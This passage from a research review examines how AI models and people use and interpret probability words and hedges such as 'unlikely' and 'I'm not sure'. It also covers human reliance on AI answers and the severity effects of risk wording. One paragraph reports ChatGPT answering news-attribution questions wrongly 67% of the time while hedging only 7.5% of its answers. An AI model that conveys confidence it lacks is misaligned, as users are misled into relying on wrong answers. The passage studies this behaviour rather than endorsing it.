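GPT-4 did much better than random guessing on all four measures, but fell well short of a perfect score on most. Its nearly perfect score for monotonicity was misleading because it often gave the same answer to every question in a series, which that measure counts as acceptable. Its score fell steeply on the last measure, which does not accept such answers. Asking GPT-4 to calculate the probability first clearly helped only with empirical consistency.

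Some of GPT-4's failures may not be mistakes, because two of the measures can contradict each other. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99 and 8 are above it, so the probabilities are 60% and 40%. In their survey ranges, "maybe" covers 41% to 61% and "unlikely" covers 13% up to 41%. The right answers are therefore "maybe" for below 99 and "unlikely" for above it. But these aren't mirror terms, so a model that gave both right answers would fail the pair-wise consistency test.

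The percentages people give for "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100 either, so a model can't always use such words as people do and also treat them as exact opposites. These tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models might do better on all four measures.

### Do the words follow the model's own confidence?

In all these tests, the model received either the probability or the data to calculate it from. In conversation, it usually has to make its own estimate, so its words are useful only if they reflect how confident it is.

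Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked each model to answer briefly and to hedge according to how sure it was. They then asked the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. If 5 did, they put the model's internal confidence at 75%. They averaged this confidence over all the answers that contained "likely" to estimate how confident the model was when it used that word.

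This approach doesn't require the model to use words as people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, a user could in principle learn what it meant. But the confidence behind each word changed from one set of questions to another, as these averages for Qwen3 32B show:

| Hedge | Facts about people and works | Exam questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 66% | 94% | 96% |
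| Likely | 63% | 92% | 96% |
| Might | 55% | 87% | 86% |
| Possibly | 50% | 85% | 86% |

The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about people and works. Within each column, the words fall roughly in the order a person would expect, but the differences are often small. They were larger in a test of spotting false answers, where "probably" averaged 67% and "possibly" 24%. GPT-5 also separated some hedges well, averaging 81% confidence for "likely" and 26% for "not completely sure" on the facts about people and works.

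Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but this was largely because Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" in the rankings. When they left out unhedged answers, the rankings became less consistent for 11 of the 13 models, so whether a model hedges at all is more informative than which hedge it uses. GPT-5's average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order every time, fell from 0.83 to 0.33.

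The instructions may have made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Liu and Cohan told them to give only a hedged answer, which might explain why Qwen3 32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide even though its answers were consistent every time. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. A different prompt that told models they were highly aware of their own confidence made the hedges even harder to tell apart.

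*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result for hedging. It compared the hedging words models use, the confidence they state as a number, and the probabilities they assign to text as they generate it. Of the three, the hedging words matched the models' accuracy best.

The two results are compatible because a model's internal confidence can differ from its accuracy. For example, a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. Liu and Cohan also found that the confidence behind a hedge tended to be higher on questions the model answered more accurately. A hedge can therefore help a user guess whether an answer is right, even if it doesn't stand for a fixed level of confidence.

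Most of this concerns words that express confidence in an answer, such as "it was likely Brent" in reply to a question about who did something. A model could use these words badly and still describe a known 5% risk correctly. The test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, which also asked models to describe how certain each forecast was, found a similar difference. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no other model scored higher for certainty. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain".

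That score is low partly because of how the test was designed. Even the most uncertain of the simulated forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might never have called one "completely uncertain", yet the scoring penalises models for leaving that phrase out. When the researchers scored the answers against the forecasts' variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

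### A measure that mistakes denial for doubt

Low-likelihood hedges also cause a problem for research on confidence. Several studies compare a model's words with its internal confidence by first having another model rate how decisive each sentence sounds, from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan use such ratings in part of their analysis, though not to calculate the confidence behind each hedge. When they checked the ratings, sentences with "highly likely" averaged 0.90 and sentences with "highly unlikely" averaged 0.06.

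But someone who writes that a drug is "highly unlikely" to cause harm is making a fairly confident claim that it won't, not expressing hesitation. If this claim appeared in all 20 of a model's repeated answers, the model's internal confidence would be 100%, but the sentence's decisiveness rating would be around 6%. The sentence would count as a serious failure to express confidence, even though its wording fits the model's internal confidence quite well.

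The instructions for the rating model contain a similar mistake. One example sentence states that there is "little chance" that anyone other than a certain novelist directed a film. The instructions give this sentence a decisiveness of only 0.129, although it is a strong claim that the novelist did direct the film. Studies that rely on such ratings may therefore underestimate how well models use negative phrases, and they shouldn't count as evidence that models are bad at writing "unlikely".

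### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"?

None of these studies counts how often models write "unlikely" rather than "a small chance" when free to choose. Most didn't offer the choice. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, like Tang and colleagues, gave their models lists in which every phrase for a small probability is negative. Petridis and colleagues let models use any phrase in the roundtrip test, but their prompt gave "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely" as examples, which probably encouraged models to write "unlikely" for low numbers.

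The free-form answers that Liu and Cohan collected would be a better source. Their method extracts every hedge and merges similar ones, while keeping "not certain" separate from "uncertain". But it also removes unnecessary adjectives, so anyone counting these phrases would have to check that "a small chance" hadn't become "a chance".

When French students had to put a 20% probability of guilt into words, all chose negative phrases. Models learn from human writing, so such a count may well find the same habit in them. But a prompt that asks about a risk could lead them to name the harm and call it "a small risk" instead.

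## How do people respond to hedges written by an AI system?

People rely less on an AI system's answer when it comes with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This helps them if the phrase appears mostly on wrong answers, but otherwise it can hurt them. The experiments behind these findings all used hedges that express doubt about the system's own answer. None tested how people respond when an AI system calls an event "unlikely" rather than saying it has "a small chance" of happening.

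### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran one of the first large experiments on the subject. They asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Of these, 290 saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers really came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong.

For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a third saw none. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

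| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, and Kim and colleagues conclude that they have stronger effects than impersonal ones. This conclusion is a bit shaky, because the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure in the table. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%. The first-person hedges did make people less willing to use the system again.

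It may seem odd that hedges placed at random could make people more accurate. They did so because the system was wrong so often that almost any extra suspicion paid off. When the system was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of people who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered that share from 92.2% to 89.2%. If w is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, adding a hedge changes people's accuracy by

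8.4w − 3.0(1 − w) percentage points.

This is positive only if the system is wrong more than about 26% of the time. For the impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. So if a system were wrong one time in ten, adding these hedges to its answers indiscriminately would probably make people less accurate. The thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, and people might treat a more accurate system differently.

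### Hedges that match the model's confidence

A hedge is more useful if it appears when the model's answer is more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely users' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence, measured as the probability the model gave to its answer, which users don't normally see. In the experiments, 301 people in the US read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

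The researchers used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers were wrong.

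For another 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. People's confidence in the answers rose clearly at each step. It also rose with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose hedges were reliable throughout.

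Better judgments about the model also didn't lead to better answers. When participants answered the exam questions themselves, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and they were no more accurate when the model's wording matched its confidence. They knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they distrusted. People in the medical experiment could search the internet instead, so hedges may help most when readers can consult another source.

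### Relying on an answer or looking it up

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced by different phrases. These are some of the results:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
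| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests that each comes from about 25 judgments. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people respond to hedges the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the start of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

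People relied on strongly confident phrases 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these rates by how often each model was wrong when it used such phrases. For GPT-4o, this gives

- English: 66.3% × 11.3% ≈ 7.5%
- Japanese: 78.9% × 14.9% ≈ 11.7%

These are estimates of how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds very confident.

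GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence phrases were weak ones. This may not protect Japanese speakers, because they were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges signal less doubt in a language where speakers use them all the time. If so, an AI system that hedged constantly in English might teach its users to ignore its hedges.

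Models seldom hedge unless asked, so how people respond to their hedges isn't yet the usual problem. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* that asked ChatGPT to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly confident ones.

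### Hedges on the wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) is the most detailed study of where hedges should go. It used recorded conversations in which a person and GPT-4.1 worked on a puzzle together. The person, who could see the pattern they had to build, described a piece. The model, which could see the 24 available pieces, placed one and reported what it had done. Many pieces looked alike, so a description such as "the pink spiral piece" could easily lead the model to place the wrong one.

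The researchers showed these conversations to 210 people in the UK, who took the person's role. For each placement, participants judged how likely it was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Their choices didn't affect the conversation. Only about 36% of the placements were right, so accepting them by default was a bad strategy.

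Each participant saw one of five versions of the AI's messages:

| Version | Accepted wrong placements | Accepted correct placements | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 85.5 |
| Precise description of the piece added | 57.1% | 78.6% | 85.7 |
| Description, plus hedges only on wrong placements | 36.4% | 73.7% | 58.5 |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% | 56.6 |
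| Original message, with the board visible | 30.1% | 64.8% | 83.3 |

People who saw the original messages couldn't tell at all which ones were right. A precise description helped a good deal even without a hedge, because readers could compare it with what they had asked for.

In the third version, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged placements fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge. People who read these messages did about as well as those who could see the board.

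No real system can place its hedges this way, since it would have to know which of its answers are wrong. The fourth version used something a real system could have. The researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 how probable it thought each of the 24 pieces was, and calculated the entropy of its answer,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability for piece i. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one piece, and about 3.2 when it spreads it evenly over all 24. They added a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among four pieces.

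This rule hedged 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones. Hedging at random would have done nearly as well, since 69% of the hedged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% on the correct placements and from 57% to 41% on the wrong ones, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The exact size of the larger drop is uncertain because it comes from few placements and Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for it. Still, people given these hedges were no better at telling correct placements from wrong ones than people given only the description, and perhaps worse.

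The two hedged versions used the same words to express doubt about the AI's choice of piece, and the AI sounded about equally unconfident in both. The large difference in people's decisions therefore comes from where the hedges appeared. To find out which wording works best, researchers would have to keep the hedges on the same placements and change the phrase.

The hedges also affected how people judged placements without a hedge. When the researchers hedged only wrong placements, people accepted fewer of the unhedged errors (37%, compared with 51% for the description alone). They may have become more suspicious in general. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors (62%, compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

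Hedging the placements that were wrong also made the conversation feel less smooth. People rated its smoothness at 3.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 with the original messages. A company that trained its models to make conversations feel smooth might therefore remove hedges that help people catch mistakes.

### Did anyone compare negative and positive wordings?

None of these experiments compared negative and positive hedges that express the same degree of confidence, and none used hedges about how probable an event is.

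| Study | Examples of hedges | What differed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but", "It's not clear, but" | First-person or impersonal wording |
| Steyvers and colleagues | "Not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure" | Confidence and direction together |
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | "I'm not sure, maybe it's", "I'm fairly sure it's" | Confidence and direction together |
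| Rathi and colleagues | "I think it's", among others | Confidence and language |
| Poelitz and colleagues | A statement of doubt about the chosen piece | Only where the hedge appeared |

The impersonal hedge "It's not clear" comes closest to describing uncertainty in the world. In the medical experiment, 7% of people who saw impersonal hedges blamed the uncertainty on the AI system's own limitations, compared with 21% of those who saw first-person hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted. But the hedge still concerned whether an answer, such as "yes", was right, not how often something happens.

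Some of the results look like an effect of direction. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer could truthfully say "I'm not completely sure" or "I'm fairly sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people never relied on answers introduced by the first phrase, but they relied on answers introduced by the second 68% of the time. The first phrase also included "maybe", which suggests much lower confidence than 80%, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain without that word.

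The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues have a similar problem, because readers saw different arguments as well as different hedges. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to explain why two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to write that it was "not sure", it gave a reason why the velocities might differ, but when told to write "somewhat sure", it gave a reason why they would be the same. People finish such sentences the same way in Teigen's test of direction. Only the shortest messages, which gave the answer and the hedge without a reason, avoided this problem.

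Chatbots seem to express doubt often with "not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* also counted the phrases chat models used to weaken their answers, and found "I'm not sure" 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times. So a test of whether a positive phrase works better would apply to many real answers.

### Do people agree about what an AI's hedge means?

For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write hedged answers at five levels of confidence. Five online workers then rated how confident each of 10,000 answers sounded, from 0 to 100. These ratings could help to show how people respond to hedges written by an AI system, but the researchers discarded most of the disagreement among the raters.

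The researchers wanted clean ratings to train a program that converts hedges into numbers. They picked out workers who had followed the instructions carefully and calculated the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings at each level. They dropped every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or about a quarter. If all the ratings had followed the same bell-shaped distribution as the careful workers', about two-thirds would have remained.

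Some of the missing ratings reflect carelessness. The instructions told workers to give a score of 0 to any refusal to answer, but some gave 100. This resembles the backward answers in surveys of probability words, though a worker might also have thought that the refusal sounded very confident. Other missing ratings may reflect real differences in how people read the same hedge, or cases in which a model wrote a phrase that didn't suit the level it was given. The filtered data can't separate these explanations or show whether people disagree more about negative hedges than positive ones.

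### Is "unlikely" read differently when a machine writes it?

No published experiment seems to have given people the same probability word and told some of them that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did. Several studies instead compare people with models. *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), for example, compared how people and GPT-4 interpret such phrases.

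Other work assumes that the source makes no difference. Petridis and colleagues predict that users will misread a model's "unlikely", but they use norms from studies in which people put numbers on words that were not presented as coming from an AI. The 20% figure for "unlikely" in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* comes partly from experiments published in 1967 and 1982.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews evidence that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Listeners take some of these motives into account when they interpret a hedge. The paper suggests that users may intuitively assume a chatbot has similar motives, although its hedges come from its training.

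Kim and colleagues asked 186 participants why they thought the AI system expressed uncertainty. A majority, 102 people, thought it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding legal liability, had instructions not to give medical advice, or wanted to seem more human.

These beliefs could raise or lower the probability that readers infer from a hedge. A reader who thinks "unlikely" is a legal precaution might take it to mean almost no risk. Another might assume that the system calculated a probability of 20% and put it into words. Readers' estimates could therefore vary more than they would for a human writer, even if the average was the same.

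The effect of the source might also change as people use a system. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. Someone who has repeatedly seen events happen after a chatbot called them "unlikely" would have good reason to stop reading the word as 20%.

### What carries over from studies of people?

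Words for probability almost certainly keep their basic meaning when an AI system uses them. People reading a chatbot's answer still know that "unlikely" means a lower probability than "likely", and their responses to an AI's "not sure" and "sure" followed the expected order. "Unlikely" presumably still draws attention to the event not happening, and "a small chance" to it happening, since this depends mostly on the language. Readers will probably still disagree about the number each word stands for, because knowing that the source is an AI doesn't give them a shared definition.

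The size of these effects is harder to predict, particularly when they depend on what readers think the speaker is doing. In the climate experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, people inferred from "unlikely" that scientists disagreed with one another. A chatbot giving its own estimate isn't taking sides in a scientific debate, so its readers might not infer this, though they might if it attributed the forecast to scientists. Collins and Mandel found that an adviser who says "unlikely" seems to be making a recommendation. That effect could also be weaker for a chatbot, or stronger if users treat it as an expert.

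The least safe inference is from answer-confidence hedges to statements such as "this is unlikely to cause harm". Relying less on an answer doesn't have to mean believing that the harm is more probable. Suppose that readers combine their own estimate with the chatbot's, giving the chatbot a weight of 0.8 when it sounds sure of its answer and 0.4 when it adds "I'm not sure, but". Both of these invented readers take "unlikely" to mean 20%:

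| Reader's own estimate of the risk | After "unlikely" | After "I'm not sure, but unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 26% | 38% |

The extra hedge makes the first reader less worried and the second more worried, although both rely on the chatbot less.

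## What changes when the unlikely event is a harm?

Readers tend to give a probability word a higher number when it describes a more serious event. Psychologists call this the severity effect. If it holds for "unlikely", someone who reads that a medicine is unlikely to cause blindness will estimate a higher risk than someone who reads that it is unlikely to cause headaches, even if the two side effects are equally common.

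The effect of severity is hard to isolate because serious events also tend to be rarer, and readers assign lower probabilities to the same word when they think the event is rare. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that severity and perceived rarity both matter, and that context also has strong effects that neither explains.

### Is the doctor being tactful?

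One explanation is that people suspect the speaker of softening bad news. A doctor who is sure that a patient will go deaf might say "possibly" to be kind, and a patient who suspects this will assume that the real probability is higher than the word suggests. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) cites a study of American English speakers in which 39% of probability words were used to be polite rather than to express uncertainty.

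To test the explanation, the researchers chose two conditions about equally common in France, insomnia and deafness. They asked 810 people to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from each one soon. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best match averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful:

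| Condition | Thought the doctor was being tactful | Best match among those who thought he was unsure | Best match among those who thought he was tactful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 57% | 71% |
| Deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% |

Within each of the last two columns, severity makes little difference. Most of the effect comes from people switching from one column to the other. If only 17% had suspected tact in the case of deafness too, the average best match would have been

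0.83 × 55% + 0.17 × 74% ≈ 58%,

slightly below the figure for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave nearly identical answers for the two, 57% and 56%.

This strongly supports the politeness account, but the question about tact came last, so someone frightened by the idea of going deaf could have given a high number first and then explained it by the doctor's tact. A better test would vary whether the doctor has a reason to be tactful, perhaps by comparing a remark to the patient with a note to a colleague.

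Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested only "possibly". They expect their account to apply to other words too, but less strongly to words that are less suited to politeness, such as "probable". "Unlikely" seems even less suited. A doctor who expects a patient to go deaf might say "possibly" to be gentle, but saying "unlikely" would be close to lying. So if politeness is the whole explanation, the severity effect should be weaker for "unlikely" than for "possibly".

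### Does severity itself raise the number?

The other explanation, which doesn't depend on the speaker's motives, is what Weber and Hilton called a "worry effect". They suggested that a serious event may draw attention to higher probabilities.

A related idea is that people lean toward the less costly mistake. Underestimating the risk of a rash does little damage, but underestimating the risk of a stroke could be fatal. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation costs a reader u and each point of overestimation costs o. The safest single estimate is then the one that has a share

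u / (u + o)

of the plausible values below it. Take a reader who thinks "unlikely" could equally well mean anything from 10% to 30%. If both mistakes cost the same, the best estimate is halfway along the range, at 20%. If underestimating is three times as costly, it is three-quarters of the way along, at 25%.

This is a sensible way to choose a number to act on, but not a good way to work out what the speaker meant. A reader who raises the estimate because a stroke is serious, and then takes extra care for the same reason, has counted the severity twice.

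Forecasts that nobody has a reason to soften, such as a technical report on a hazard to people the reader doesn't know, can help distinguish the two explanations. In these forecasts, the severity effect should mostly disappear if it comes from politeness, but remain if severity itself raises the estimate. Harris and Corner, who studied environmental risks in 2011, favour the second explanation, and tact is a less natural reading of a statement about the environment than of a doctor's bad news. Both explanations could still be true, with politeness adding to the effect when a doctor speaks to a patient.

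The explanations also make different predictions about chatbots. If politeness causes the severity effect, readers who don't think software tries to spare their feelings should show little of it. They should show the usual effect if the consequences of mistakes cause it.

### Severity and false reassurance

Petridis and colleagues expect people to underestimate the probability that a model means by "unlikely". The severity effect, however, raises people's estimates, and it should be strongest for the harms where false reassurance would be most dangerous.

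Readers already take "unlikely" to mean about 20%, and the most serious side effects of common medicines are usually far rarer than that. If readers raise their estimate further because the event is a harm, it becomes less accurate. Bonnefon and Villejoubert warn that people who overestimate the probability of a side effect may choose the wrong treatment.

The size of the effect for "unlikely" is also uncertain. For "possibly", it was 8 points, less than the typical difference between two readers of the same word. A reader who takes a phrase to mean a higher probability doesn't necessarily act more cautiously, because decisions also depend on the phrase's direction, which is whether it draws attention to the event happening or not happening.

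### The landslide game

Juanchich and colleagues (2020) tested how direction affects decisions about a harm by comparing the IPCC's negative phrases with positive ones such as "a small probability".

The researchers first checked that the two vocabularies conveyed the same numbers. They gave 196 American workers and 198 British students eight sentences about climate change, worded in one vocabulary or the other, with a button that showed the IPCC's definitions. Estimates for the three lowest probability levels didn't differ significantly between the vocabularies. The only clear difference was at the middle level, where the British students gave "evenly likely" a higher number than "about as likely as not". The positive phrases matched the IPCC's ranges about as well as the IPCC's own phrases did. Among the Americans, 82% of estimates for "unlikely" fell inside the range, compared with 86%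 for "a small probability". Among the British students, the figures were 67% and 66%.

In the main experiment, 55 people from a university's participant pool played an expert who decides whether to evacuate an area after reading a landslide forecast. They won and lost points as follows:

| Decision | Landslide | No landslide |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | +20 | −5 |
| Stay | −50 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a landslide, evacuating is the better choice when

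20p − 5(1 − p) > −50p,

which simplifies to p > 1/15, or about 6.7%. The game set the probability at 1%, 10%, 33% or 66%, the top of the IPCC's range for each phrase. The best strategy was therefore to evacuate every time except at the lowest level. Each person made 48 decisions, half of them with each vocabulary, and found out after each one whether there had been a landslide.

| Share of all decisions | Negative phrases | Positive phrases |
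|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and there was a landslide | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated, and there was no landslide | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

People made more wrong decisions with the positive phrases but scored more points, because the game punished a missed evacuation so heavily. Assuming that landslides were equally common with both vocabularies, the positive phrases turned about 5 in every 100 decisions from a missed evacuation into a correct one, worth 70 points each. They also added 14 needless evacuations at 5 points each. The net gain was

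5 × 70 − 14 × 5 = 280 points per 100 decisions.

In this game, the penalty for failing to evacuate when necessary was 14 times the penalty for evacuating needlessly. If people had made the same choices, the positive phrases would have led to better results at any ratio above 14/5, or 2.8. The ratio is well above that for some warnings, such as one that a gas heater has "a small chance" of leaking, because checking the heater takes little effort. But refusing a needed medicine because of "a small chance" of harm is equivalent to evacuating needlessly, and it could harm the person as much as the side effect would.

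The totals are also weaker evidence about "unlikely" than they seem. They include the middle level, where the negative phrase was "about as likely as not". People evacuated more often with the positive phrases at every level, but scored more points with them only at the two higher levels. Scores with "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" were similar to those with the positive phrases.

Still, the effect on behaviour was large. Given how often the game produced landslides, people must have evacuated in about half of the rounds with positive phrases and about a third of those with negative ones. The difference remained even though players saw the results of their decisions. In the experiments on shooting suspects, direction had little effect when people got feedback. The landslide players had less practice, since they saw each phrase only six times.

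### Useful or trusted?

The landslide players also rated how useful, informative and accurate each forecast was. They preferred the negative phrases for the three lower levels and the positive phrase for the middle one. This preference makes sense because most of the low-probability forecasts were followed by no landslide, as "unlikely" suggests. Juanchich and colleagues checked whether players rated the negative phrases higher because they had made more correct decisions with them, but found no clear evidence that they did.

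The results for trust were the opposite. Participants imagined that a local community had stayed put because of a forecast and that a landslide had then caused many casualties. They blamed the forecaster less, and said they would trust the forecaster more in future, when the forecast had used a positive phrase.

The question about trust covered only a disaster that the forecast had called improbable, so the answers don't show that people generally trust positive phrases more. Positive phrases also made needless evacuations nearly twice as common, and nobody rated their trust in a forecaster after one.

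The landslide result is now a standard example of the dangers of "unlikely". In a 2025 paper on climate forecasts, Juanchich and colleagues write that people playing a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". They later cite evidence that negative phrases lead to less cautious decisions. Both references come from the same experiment with 55 people. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the needless evacuations and the higher number of wrong decisions.

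### Pessimistic about what?

Other experiments compare "unlikely" with a number instead of a positive phrase. Four of them, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, used forecasts from a hypothetical financial expert. When the probability was low, people interpreted forecasts in words more pessimistically than equivalent forecasts in numbers. They also inferred different recommendations from the two versions, and these inferences statistically accounted for the effect of the format on their decisions.

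"Pessimistic" is easy to misunderstand here. A financial forecast is usually about something good, such as a stock rising, so a phrase that points away from the event is bad news. When the event is a harm, the same phrase is good news:

| Forecast | Points toward | How it should sound |
|---|---|---|
| The stock is unlikely to rise | no gain | discouraging |
| The stock has a 25% chance of rising | a gain | encouraging |
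| The drug is unlikely to cause harm | no harm | reassuring |
| The drug has a 25% chance of causing harm | harm | alarming |

If direction works the same way for harms, readers should take "unlikely to cause harm" more *optimistically* than an equivalent percentage. Juanchich and colleagues (2020) make a similar prediction about a flood wall, though they didn't test it. People should be more cautious when told the wall is "unlikely" to hold than when told there is "a chance" it will hold, because the negative phrase points toward the flood. The landslide game did involve a harm, and its results fit the prediction, but it compared negative phrases with positive ones, not with numbers.

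Some evidence on medicines seems to contradict the prediction. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) describes an experiment on side effects with probabilities of 14% or less, published by Peters and others in 2014. People were *more* willing to take the medicine when they saw numbers than descriptions without numbers, apparently because the descriptions made the risk seem larger.

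The two findings can be reconciled. The financial experiments used numbers meant to match the words, so mainly the direction differed. On a medicine label, the number that replaces a vague word is usually much smaller than what readers take the word to mean. If the true risk is 2%, a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% will probably find "a 2% chance of harm" more reassuring, even though it points toward the harm, because the risk now looks ten times smaller. If the true risk is 20%, the number matches what that reader already assumed, and the direction could decide which version sounds safer.

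Jenkins and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Doyle and others in which more people recommended evacuating before a volcanic eruption when the forecast gave a range of numbers than when it used words. Doyle and colleagues thought people found the numbers more certain. The study isn't evidence about "unlikely", though its result resembles the expected reversal, because the ranges included 45–55% and 73–83%.

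### When the unlikely harm happens

If "unlikely" means 20%, events that a good forecaster calls unlikely should happen one time in five. People seem to make little allowance for this. In the first of three experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, 291 people read about a volcanologist's forecast of how far lava would flow. The volcanologist called it "unlikely" that the lava would reach 3.5 km, gave this a "20% likelihood", or used both the word and the number. The lava then went further than that.

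People rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning this. All versions of the forecast lost credibility, with the word alone losing the most and the number alone the least. Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" helped little, since this version still lost significantly more credibility than the number alone. People rated the forecast as more correct when it gave the number first, with "unlikely" in brackets, than when it gave the word alone.

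A second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts of a flood or a forest fire, found that a range of "10–30%" protected credibility as well as "20%" did. In the third, with 246 people, a narrower range of "15–25%" made no significant difference. So numbers seem to help even when they are given as a range.

But the damage to credibility didn't show up in what people said they would do. Jenkins and colleagues asked people whether a nearby city should be evacuated if the same volcanologist made the same forecast two years later. Whichever version they had read, people leaned more toward evacuation than before, and after the flood or fire they would pay more for home insurance. These choices are hard to interpret as measures of trust, because someone who distrusted the volcanologist might ignore the forecast, or might evacuate because the last "unlikely" event happened. Many participants who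 chose evacuation said it was better to be safe than sorry.

### Credit for being right

Jenkins and colleagues recommend using numbers for unlikely events "wherever possible", but they asked only about events that happened. In the investment experiments by Collins and Mandel, when the stock didn't rise, participants found an adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible than one who had given a number.

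Their figures allow a rough calculation of which effect matters more over many forecasts. In their larger experiment, giving a number instead of "unlikely" raised the adviser's credibility by 0.80 standard deviations if the event happened and lowered it by 0.46 if it didn't. For an event with probability p, the average benefit of using a number is therefore about

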